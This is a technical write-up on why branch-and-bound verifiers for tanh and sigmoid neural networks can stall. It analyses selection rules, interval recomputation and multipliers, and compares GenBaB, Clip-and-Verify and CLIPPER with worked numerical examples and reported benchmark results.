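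*Beta-CROWN* proves that the bound equals the minimum of the linear program with split constraints if the pre-activation intervals are fixed and the slopes of the lines and the multipliers are both optimal. The pass computes this bound much faster than a conventional solver because it runs on a graphics processor and handles many parts at once. On a benchmark of 100 properties of a deep image classifier, the search with multipliers needed 205 branches on average, compared with 2,455 for the method of Xu and colleagues with the same rule for choosing neurons. The multipliers may not account for the whole difference, since the two methods also optimise the intervals of hidden neurons differently.

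### Multipliers that stop too early

Any multipliers β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so a verifier can stop optimising them at any time without risking a false proof. But it may then fail to prove a property that holds, and if it stops too early on every part, branch-and-bound stalls again.

Suppose the verifier starts every part with all multipliers at zero and takes ten plain gradient steps of size 0.01. Xu and colleagues also use ten steps per part, but to optimise the slopes of the lines. On small parts next to x = 0, the linear function is close to 0.35 + x. The gradient is about 2 for the multiplier of the constraint on 2x and about 1 for that of the constraint on x. After ten steps, the multipliers are therefore about 0.2 and 0.1, which reduces the slope by 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The remaining slope of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15. Further splitting cannot improve this limit, because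 the multipliers start again from zero on every new part.

In this example, the verifier can fix the problem by starting each part with the multipliers of its parent. The steps then accumulate along the path, and the search proves the property on the part with x in [−0.125, 0]. More generally, let m be the margin, and let the optimisation error be the difference between the best bound that multipliers can give and the one the verifier computes. Since f is at least m at the point where the relaxation attains its minimum,

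computed bound ≥ m − (gap of the relaxation) − (optimisation error).

If the gap goes to zero, the search ends as long as the optimisation error eventually stays below some fixed number smaller than m. The error needs to go to zero only if the verifier has to handle arbitrarily small margins.

### Empty parts that escape detection

In a network with more than one hidden layer, a linear program can fail to detect an empty part. Let

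F(x) = 0.66 − tanh(tanh(x)), on [0, 1],

which has a margin of 0.018. The pre-activation of the second neuron is tanh(x), which never exceeds 0.762. But the relaxation of the first neuron uses the tangent at x = 0.5, which reaches 0.855 at x = 1, so the verifier assigns the second neuron the interval [0, 0.855]. After four midpoint cuts, the uppermost piece is [0.802, 0.855]. It contains no input, but the relaxation still has a solution there, with a bound of about −0.034.

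If the search now splits only the second neuron, it never discards all the pieces, because the bound is still negative even at the lower end of the interval, where it is 0.66 − tanh(0.802) ≈ −0.005. Splitting the first neuron once, at x = 0.5, solves the problem. The new tangents reach at most 0.784, so the second pre-activation cannot satisfy the constraint that it be at least 0.802 on either side of the split. Suitable multipliers therefore raise the bound without limit.

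The search would be safe even if the relaxation never showed that the part was empty. As the previous section showed, the bound becomes positive once the verifier enforces the weighted sums and constraints and all the intervals are narrow enough, because ω is still an input in X. Undetected empty parts can slow the search, but they can stall it only if some interval that matters stays wide.

### A neuron that is never cut

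The last stall can occur even when the verifier enforces every split constraint exactly. Suppose the verifier always splits the interval for 2x and keeps the original interval [−1, 1] for the second neuron. We use the tighter convex and concave envelopes to rule out badly chosen lines as the cause.

On [−1, 1], the concave envelope of tanh is the line 0.055 + 0.816x up to x = 0.458, and the curve itself beyond that. On [−2, 2], the convex envelope of tanh follows the curve up to −0.770. For x ≤ −0.385, the relaxation of f is therefore

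0.295 + tanh(2x) − 0.816x.

The lower bound on f has its minimum, −0.058, at x = −0.509. The relaxation of the first neuron is already exact there, so splitting that neuron cannot improve the bound. The part that contains this point still has a bound of −0.058 after any number of splits. The true value of f at this point is 0.050, and the whole difference of 0.108 comes from the relaxation of the second neuron.

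The problem affects more than one path through the tree. The relaxation is negative for all x between about −0.745 and −0.305, or 22% of the input interval. After ten rounds of halving, about 225 of the 1,024 pieces remain undecided, and the number roughly doubles with each further round. With the straight lines of Zhang and colleagues, the bound starts at −0.251 and rises as the search cuts the first neuron, but it never exceeds −0.058. A user watching the first few cuts would see steady progress and might not suspect a stall.

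Cutting only the second neuron works, even though the first keeps its original envelope.

| Interval for x | Lower bound on f | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −0.058 | undecided, split at 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0.151 | discard |
| [−1, 0] | −0.032 | undecided, split at −0.5 |
| [−1, −0.5] | 0.038 | discard |
| [−0.5, 0] | 0.049 | discard |

This success depends on the first neuron's envelope being exact around the minimum of f. If the verifier instead keeps one fixed line for that neuron, the bound at x = −1 remains −0.251, and cutting only the second neuron also stalls.

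A fixed ranking by weight leads to the bad choice. The two neurons have output weights of the same size, but their input weights are 2 and 1. A rule that scores each neuron by the product of its weights gives the first neuron 2 and the second 1. Cutting changes the intervals but not the weights, so the rule selects the first neuron every time.

*Closing the Loop* uses a score that does change during the search. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, estimates the benefit of each cut from the size of the bound's gradient at each neuron, and makes the cut with the highest score. Near x = −0.509, the relevant slopes are about 0.41 for the first neuron and 0.82 for the second, so such a score would avoid the stall in this example. But the gradient need not shrink as an interval narrows, so the score alone does not guarantee that the search returns to every neuron.

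Keeping old intervals is also common. Shi and colleagues explain that GenBaB saves time by updating only the interval of the neuron it has just cut. *Beta-CROWN* can recompute the intervals of hidden neurons, but for each layer it uses only split constraints from earlier layers. Both neurons of f are in the first layer, so cutting 2x would not narrow the interval for x. In a ReLU network, old intervals can slow the search but cannot make it endless, since the search can split each neuron only once.

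### Fair selection rules

A fair selection rule prevents a neuron from being neglected in this way because it keeps cutting every interval that matters. As before, every cut must also leave at least a fixed fraction α of the interval on each side, so that cut points do not drift towards an endpoint.

We can make any rule fair by reserving some of the cuts, as with the longest side of an input box. At least one of every k consecutive cuts on each path must split the widest interval among the neurons that can affect the output, and the existing rule chooses the others. We assume that intervals never grow, which the verifier can ensure by intersecting each new interval with the old one.

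Suppose there are N such neurons, with initial intervals no wider than R₀, and let R be any smaller positive width. We now show that all the intervals eventually become no wider than R.

1. As long as some interval is wider than R, every reserved cut goes to an interval wider than R.
2. After j reserved cuts, an interval is at most (1 − α)ʲR₀ wide. It can therefore receive at most J reserved cuts while it is wider than R, where J is log(R₀/R) / log(1/(1 − α)), rounded up.
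3. With N intervals, at most NJ reserved cuts can take place before every interval is at most R wide.
4. At least one cut in every k is reserved, so this happens after at most kNJ cuts on any path.

Since R can be as small as we like, all the widths go to zero on every infinite path. We showed in the previous section that the gap at ω is at most a sum of terms A·r², one for each neuron, where r is the width of its interval and A is a fixed number. If we choose R so that the sum of the terms A·R² is below the margin, we get a limit on the depth of the tree.

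For f with envelopes, both values of A are about 0.192, so a width of R = 0.359 is small enough. Halving an interval of width 4 four times brings it below R, so J = 4. If every fifth cut is reserved, no path has more than 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 cuts. In the actual search, every path ends within ten cuts. The weight-based rule assigns the first four cuts to the first neuron. The fifth cut goes to the second neuron because its interval is then the widest, and the tenth cut goes there too. The last table shows that two cuts of the second neuron are enough.

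Another fix is to multiply each score by the interval's current width, just as some rules for input boxes multiply by side length. By the same argument, if the other factor stays between two positive constants, the rule must eventually return to a neglected neuron. In the example, the scores start at 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 2 = 2, and the second neuron gets the fourth cut even if ties go to the first. The guarantee is lost if the other factor can drop to zero, as a gradient can.

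Fairness is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary, since cutting only the second neuron of f also proved the property.

### Recomputing every interval

The verifier can also fix the stall in f without changing its selection rule, by recomputing every neuron's interval after each cut using all the split constraints. Restricting 2x to [−1, 0] then also restricts x to [−0.5, 0], so the second neuron's interval shrinks whenever the first one's does. With envelopes, cuts of the first neuron at 0 and −1 now prove the property.

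In larger networks, recomputation doesn't always make up for an unfair rule. Consider first-layer neurons with pre-activations zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, and suppose the rule keeps cutting only some of them. If the weight vector of an uncut neuron is a combination of the others,

wⱼ = c₁w₁ + … + c_p w_p,

its exact recomputed interval is at most |c₁|r₁ + … + |c_p|r_p wide, where r₁, …, r_p are the widths of the intervals that the rule cuts. This goes to zero, so the uncut neuron causes no lasting error. If this holds for every uncut neuron in the first layer, and the verifier also recomputes the deeper intervals, all the widths go to zero and the convergence proof applies.

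If wⱼ is not such a combination, the input can move in a direction that changes zⱼ but leaves all the cut pre-activations unchanged. Unless the edges of the input box prevent this movement, the interval for zⱼ stays wide. For example, if the first neuron of a network receives only x₁ and the second only x₂, cutting the first any number of times does not narrow the interval for the second. The selection rule must then be fair, at least among enough neurons to determine the rest.

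Recomputation also takes time, because each interval needs its own lower and upper bound. If every hidden neuron had its own slopes and multipliers, the number of variables in a network with L layers of d neurons would grow as L²d². *Beta-CROWN* shares slopes and multipliers among the neurons of a layer, which reduces this to L²d but loosens the bounds somewhat. Reserving occasional cuts for the widest interval takes less computation and guarantees convergence for any weights.

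### Stalls, slow searches and rounding

A search that reaches its time limit without an answer has not necessarily stalled. If we replace the constant 0.35 in f with 0.3003, the margin falls to about 0.000017. Cutting only the second neuron, with the same envelopes as before, gives these lower bounds on the parts that contain the minimum.

| Cuts | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.108 |
| 1 | −0.082 |
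| 2 | −0.011 |
| 3 | −0.0036 |
| 4 | −0.0012 |
| 5 | −0.0003 |
| 6 | −0.00002 |
| 7 | positive |

The search is slower than before, when two cuts were enough, but it has not stalled, because the bounds keep approaching the true minimum.

A finite record of bounds can't prove that a search has stalled, since the next cut might split the neglected neuron. But a verifier can look for a cause by comparing f(ω) with the lower bound and calculating how much of the difference comes from each neuron. If one neuron accounts for most of the gap and its interval has not changed for many cuts, the selection rule is the likely problem. If every interval is narrow but the bound is still poor, the multipliers or the links between neurons are worth checking.

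In the stall at x = −0.509, the interval for 2x starts with width 4. After 25 halvings in single precision, or 54 in double precision, its ends are neighbouring floating-point numbers, so it cannot be halved again. The bound is still about −0.058 at that point, so higher precision would only prolong the search without proving anything.

Rounding errors can also stop a bound from improving, even though the method converges in exact arithmetic. If the margin of f were 10⁻⁹, rounding errors of around 10⁻⁷ in single precision could hide it, however narrow the intervals were. Higher precision would help in this case, but a fairer selection rule would not.

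## How existing verifiers measure up to the conditions

Four questions decide whether hidden splitting is certain to converge in a real verifier:

- Does the verifier enforce the split constraints when it computes a bound?
- Does it recompute the intervals of neurons it has not cut?
- Does its selection rule keep returning to every interval that matters?
- Do its cut points stay away from the ends of the intervals?

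A verifier doesn't need to recompute intervals if its selection rule is fair. In some networks, it doesn't need a fair selection rule if it recomputes intervals. The table compares three recent systems: GenBaB (Shi and colleagues), the clipping method in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), and CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop*.

| | GenBaB | Clip-and-Verify | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
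| Enforces split constraints | yes, with multipliers | yes, also as limits on the input | fully only for cuts of the initial state |
| Recomputes other intervals | no | partly | yes |
| Guarantees fair selection | no | no | no |
| Keeps cuts away from the ends | yes, in effect | depends on the host verifier | uses midpoints, rounded to a grid |
| Main theorems | none on completeness | exact bounds under one constraint | soundness |

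None of the three papers offers a termination theorem for tanh or sigmoid networks like the one for Charon.

### How GenBaB chooses a neuron

GenBaB first tries to prove the property with a single linear bound and branches only if that fails. It stores each part as a list of lower and upper limits for the pre-activations. It enforces each cut with multipliers and updates only the interval of the neuron it has cut, so an interval can shrink only if GenBaB cuts it directly. In a network with four layers of 100 neurons, a path that cuts every neuron once is 400 cuts long.

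GenBaB's selection rule scores each possible cut by estimating the bound it would produce. It draws new lines for the neuron on each half of its interval and combines them with coefficients already computed for the later layers to bound the output in terms of the neuron's pre-activation. It then replaces the pre-activation with two linear functions of the input, stored during the initial pass, and minimises the result over the input box. This skips the layers between the neuron and the input.

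The score has an advantage over a fixed ranking by weight because it shows little gain from cutting a very narrow interval, whose lines would hardly change. But its formula contains no multipliers, so the estimate leaves out the split constraints and can rank a useless cut above a useful one.

We can see this in the earlier example f(x) = 0.35 + tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [−1, 1]. Suppose the search has narrowed 2x to [−1.03125, −1] but has never cut the second neuron. The lower bound is then −0.058. For each possible cut, the table shows this kind of score's estimates for the two halves and the bounds a verifier gets when it applies the constraints.

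| Cut | Estimates, constraints ignored | Bounds, constraints applied |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, at the midpoint | −0.067 and −0.065 | −0.058 and −0.058 |
| Second neuron, at 0 | −0.060 and −0.104 | −0.032, and one half empty |

A rule that compares the worse halves, or the averages, cuts the first neuron again, although only cutting the second helps. One cut earlier, with 2x in [−1.0625, −1], the same calculation favours the second neuron, so a search that starts from the whole interval may never encounter this problem. The example shows only that the score cannot replace a fair rule. Neither the paper nor its appendix states a completeness theorem, and GenBaB runs until no parts remain or the time limit expires.

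Shi and colleagues tested the effect of unfair selection on vision transformers, which contain products, quotients and exponentials as well as ReLUs. They allowed the search to split only the ReLUs, so the other functions kept their initial error throughout. On four transformers, this restricted search proved 47, 70, 63 and 55 properties, while GenBaB, which can split all of these functions, proved 49, 72, 65 and 56. The restricted search proved only one or two fewer properties per network within the time limit, but the searches may have been too short for the error in the unsplit functions to become the main obstacle.

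### Is a finite table of cut points safe?

Before verification, GenBaB tries many cut points for each possible interval and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces, so it does not always cut at the midpoint. For tanh on [0, 2] with chords and midpoint tangents, the best point is about 0.9, and the area is only 4% smaller than with a midpoint cut. On [0, 5], the best point is about 1.4, and the area is less than half that of a midpoint cut, because the curve is almost flat beyond 2.

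The table covers intervals with endpoints between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. During the search, GenBaB looks up the closest tabulated interval and uses its cut point. If the lookup gives no valid point, GenBaB tries the midpoint. Building the table takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 seconds for a tanh network, and one table works for every property of the network.

The cuts in this table depend on the interval, so we need to check that they cannot keep removing ever thinner pieces and leave an interval of positive width. Once the search cuts an interval at a point p, p is an endpoint of both pieces and cannot lie strictly inside any later interval on the same path. If the tabulated points lie on the same 0.01 grid, there are at most 999 of them, so after at most 999 cuts of one neuron, every later cut of that neuron on the path is at a midpoint. The interval's width then halves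 with each cut and goes to zero if the cuts continue.

This argument is correct if a "valid" point must lie strictly inside the interval, which the paper does not state explicitly. If an endpoint counted as valid, the search could cut [0.3, 0.9] at 0.3, get the same interval back as one of the pieces, and repeat the cut forever.

Inside the table's range, each cut also stays at least 0.005 from both ends of the interval, because the closest tabulated interval differs from the real one by at most 0.005 at each end and its cut point is at least 0.01 inside. Outside the range, some cuts remove very little. For [4.9, 100], the closest entry is [4.9, 5], so the first cut removes less than 0.1% of the length. At most nine such cuts can occur in a row before midpoints are used, so they waste time but do not prevent convergence.

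The table therefore satisfies the condition on cut points for every neuron that the search cuts infinitely often, but it does not help when the score leads the search to cut a neuron only finitely often.

### What GenBaB gained in experiments

Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, and tried to prove that the predicted class stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. They removed images that a simple linear bound could already verify and images for which a gradient-descent attack found a counterexample. They kept up to 100 of the remaining images per network and allowed 300 seconds for each. The success rates below therefore apply only to these hard problems.

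| Network | No branching | Older score, midpoints | New score, midpoints | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The first number in a network's name is the number of layers, and the second is the number of neurons per layer. GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The older score generalises a rule that Bunel and colleagues designed for ReLU networks. It discards the remaining linear terms soon after the neuron instead of following them to the input.

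Most of the improvement comes from the new score. On the smallest sigmoid network, branching with the older score adds six proofs, and changing the score adds another 23. The tabulated cut points add at most one proof on the sigmoid and tanh networks, but eight on the small GeLU network. On the largest GeLU network, however, branching with the new score proves three fewer properties than branching with the older one, and adding the tabulated points makes up the difference.

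Branching still helps at larger perturbations. At 8/255, GenBaB raises the count from 16 to 37 on a 4×100 sigmoid network and from 11 to 19 on a tanh network of the same size.

Shi and colleagues also tested networks on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without filtering them. Branching raised the number of verified images from 62 to 71 on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons. With nine such layers, the number stayed at 62. The attack found counterexamples for only eight images, leaving 30 with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds on the unproved images are too loose for branching to help, possibly because the network wasn't trained for robustness.

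This explanation fits the error recursion for deep networks, in which each layer passes on earlier layers' errors and may amplify them. GenBaB's fixed intervals make the problem worse, because a loose interval in the eighth layer stays loose until the search cuts that neuron. But the paper reports no interval widths or errors for individual neurons, so its data cannot confirm the explanation.

### Carrying a cut back to the input

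Zhou and colleagues use linear functions that the verifier has already stored to update the fixed intervals without recomputing each one from scratch. If a cut requires a pre-activation z to be at least s, then the stored upper bound on z, a linear function of the input, must also be at least s. This gives a linear constraint on the input for any activation function and any cut point.

Relaxed clipping, the version that needs less computation, shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all inputs that satisfy the constraint. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. In one example with three hidden layers, this takes 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

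With one input, relaxed clipping cures the stall caused by a neglected neuron, just as full recomputation does. With many inputs it may achieve nothing. Take the earlier neuron with pre-activation (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/50 and every input between −1 and 1. If a cut requires this value to be at most s, the constraint gives

x₁ ≤ 50s + 99,

because the other 99 inputs could all be −1. The limit is below 1 only if s is below −1.96. The pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], so almost every upper limit on it leaves the box unchanged.

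Complete clipping avoids this loss by using the constraint directly when it bounds a neuron. It adds the constraint with a multiplier and finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the values at which the slope for some input changes sign. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. "Complete" refers to this full use of the constraints, not to a guarantee that the search ends with an answer. When there are many neurons, the method is applied to only some of them, so the others may keep wide intervals.

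Clipping is also limited in deeper layers because it does not improve the stored functions. In the earlier network F(x) = 0.66 − tanh(tanh(x)) on [0, 1], the stored lines for the first neuron are a chord and a tangent, with values 0.381 and 0.462 at x = 0.5. The stored interval for the second neuron therefore stays 0.08 wide, however closely clipping narrows the input around 0.5. The resulting error in the bound is at most about 0.003, which matters only when the margin is small, but wider initial intervals leave larger errors. To remove these errors, the verifier has to cut the second neuron or recompute its stored lines.

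In the experiments, clipping mainly reduced the number of parts. On one set of control problems solved by input splitting, complete clipping cut the number of parts from 142 million to 5.3 million and the time from 115 to 84 seconds, while proving the same 40 properties. On another set, it halved the number of parts but took almost twice as long as searching without it. The hidden-splitting results cover ReLU networks and one set of vision transformers, where relaxed or complete clipping with *Beta-CROWN* raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61% and halved the average time. These results do not show how much clipping helps on tanh or sigmoid classifiers.

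### Splitting the states of a controlled system

CLIPPER verifies a network that controls a physical system, such as a vehicle, over many time steps. At each step, the network takes the system's state as input and outputs a command, and the dynamics determine the next state. If the dynamics are nonlinear, relaxing them adds an error that splitting neurons cannot remove. CLIPPER can therefore split the coordinates of the state at any time step, as well as the controller's pre-activation intervals.

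Cutting the initial state is ordinary input splitting. CLIPPER recomputes its bounds for each cell, so these cuts also narrow the controller's intervals, and the search can converge without cutting any neurons. Cuts at later steps are riskier. CLIPPER encloses all states that the system can reach at that step in a box, divides the box into cells and restarts the calculation from each cell. A cell may contain only states that the system never reaches, but from which it would break the requirement. As with the empty parts in a network, further cuts at that step can't discard every piece of such a cell, so CLIPPER has to tighten its bounds at earlier steps first.

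The enclosures of the dynamics also limit convergence. CLIPPER computes upper and lower values for each nonlinear function on a fixed grid and joins them with flat pieces. Cutting along a grid line lets it fit tighter linear bounds to these values, but does not bring the values closer to the function. For x² on a grid with spacing 0.1, any such enclosure has a gap of at least 0.0025 in the middle of each grid interval. A cut between grid lines does not help, because CLIPPER extends the enclosure outwards to the nearest line. The bounds therefore cannot converge fully unless the verifier also builds a finer grid, and without one it may fail to prove a property that holds by a small margin.

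*Closing the Loop* proves that its relaxations and refinements are sound, but does not claim that the search always ends. CLIPPER produced results on 10 of 12 benchmark instances. The requirement holds in eight of the twelve, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those.

On all 12 instances, the selection rule cut only states, never neurons. The paper's explanation is that most of the error comes from the dynamics. This is plausible for a unicycle model whose controller has 500 ReLUs, of which only seven could switch between active and inactive in the initial pass. It is less convincing for the spacecraft-docking instance, which CLIPPER failed to prove. That instance has linear dynamics, which need no relaxation, and a controller with two layers of 256 tanh neurons. The tanh relaxations may have contributed to the failure, although the boxes that CLIPPER carries from step to step and the nonlinear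 speed limit also lose precision.

A test on an emergency braking system supports the same conclusion. This system also has linear dynamics, and a convolutional network issues the braking command. Earlier work had left 3,868 cells of the state space undecided, and CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them. According to the paper, the remaining 2,752 will probably require cuts of the controller's neurons. CLIPPER supports such cuts, but its selection rule has never produced one.

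### Two earlier approaches for sigmoid networks

VeriNet (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) already branched on sigmoid and tanh neurons. It relies on a commercial linear programming solver, which can enforce the weighted sums and split constraints together. When Shi and colleagues ran VeriNet on three MNIST tanh networks, it proved 31, 30 and 16 properties. Their own verifier proved 65, 72 and 58 without branching, so the quality of the initial bounds mattered more than branching. They could not run VeriNet on larger networks because they had no licence for the solver.

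*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexample-guided refinement. The method starts with a coarse relaxation and looks for an input that violates the requirement under that relaxation. If the real network satisfies the requirement at that input, the counterexample is spurious, and the method tightens the relaxation to rule it out. The main application is a classifier joined to a second network that generates realistically altered images. The generator has one sigmoid per output value, or 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, according to the restatement of the method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

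The restatement includes a theorem that each refinement is sound, so the new relaxation still covers everything the network can do. The theorem doesn't prove termination, because a procedure that rules out one spurious counterexample at a time could always find another slightly further along. The earlier argument about cutting at the solution of the relaxation suggests that the procedure would terminate if the new bounds were exact at the cut point, their slopes stayed bounded, and it always refined the neuron with the largest error.

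Wu and colleagues report that, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, refinement consistently solved more sigmoid problems than the initial relaxation alone. However, their result of 96 proofs out of 100 on the nine-layer MNIST sigmoid network is doubtful, because the attack by Shi and colleagues found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images. If both teams used the same network, images and perturbations, at least four of the 96 proofs must be wrong. Shi and colleagues add that *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), which shares three authors with their paper, also reports the problem. An implementation error or a difference in setup could explain the discrepancy, so it does not show that the refinement method itself is unsound.

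### Telling a stall from a slow search

A timeout does not prove a stall. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, input splitting without clipping reached its three-day limit on a stability property of a simulated quadrotor. The search finished after 58 hours and 2.6 billion parts with relaxed clipping, and after 22 hours and 1.1 billion parts with complete clipping. The search without clipping was probably just slow, but a user could not have known that from the timeout alone.

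The plots by Shi and colleagues show the number of proofs rising with the time allowed, so some searches that look stuck early on do finish. The plots give no information about the searches that never finished.

To compare f(ω) with the lower bound as described earlier, a verifier could record, for a sample of the undecided parts and their ancestors, the width of each interval, the number of cuts since the search last cut that interval, the computed bound, and the exact bound from a linear program with all split constraints. The linear program also provides ω, which the usual bounding pass does not reliably do because the best multipliers can make the linear function flat, so that every point minimizes it.

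| What the log shows along a path | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap between f(ω) and the exact bound falls to about a quarter whenever all intervals halve | slow convergence |
| The gap levels off, and most of it comes from a neuron that the search has not cut for a long time | unfair selection |
| The exact bound rises, but the computed bound does not | multipliers stop too early |
| The linear program has no solution, but the computed bound stays negative | undetected empty part |

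The factor of a quarter comes from the squared widths in the error limit and holds only approximately, once the intervals are small. For a network with a few hundred neurons, solving linear programs for a few dozen parts would add little time to a search that has already run for 300 seconds. None of the papers reports these quantities, so either explanation could account for their timeouts.
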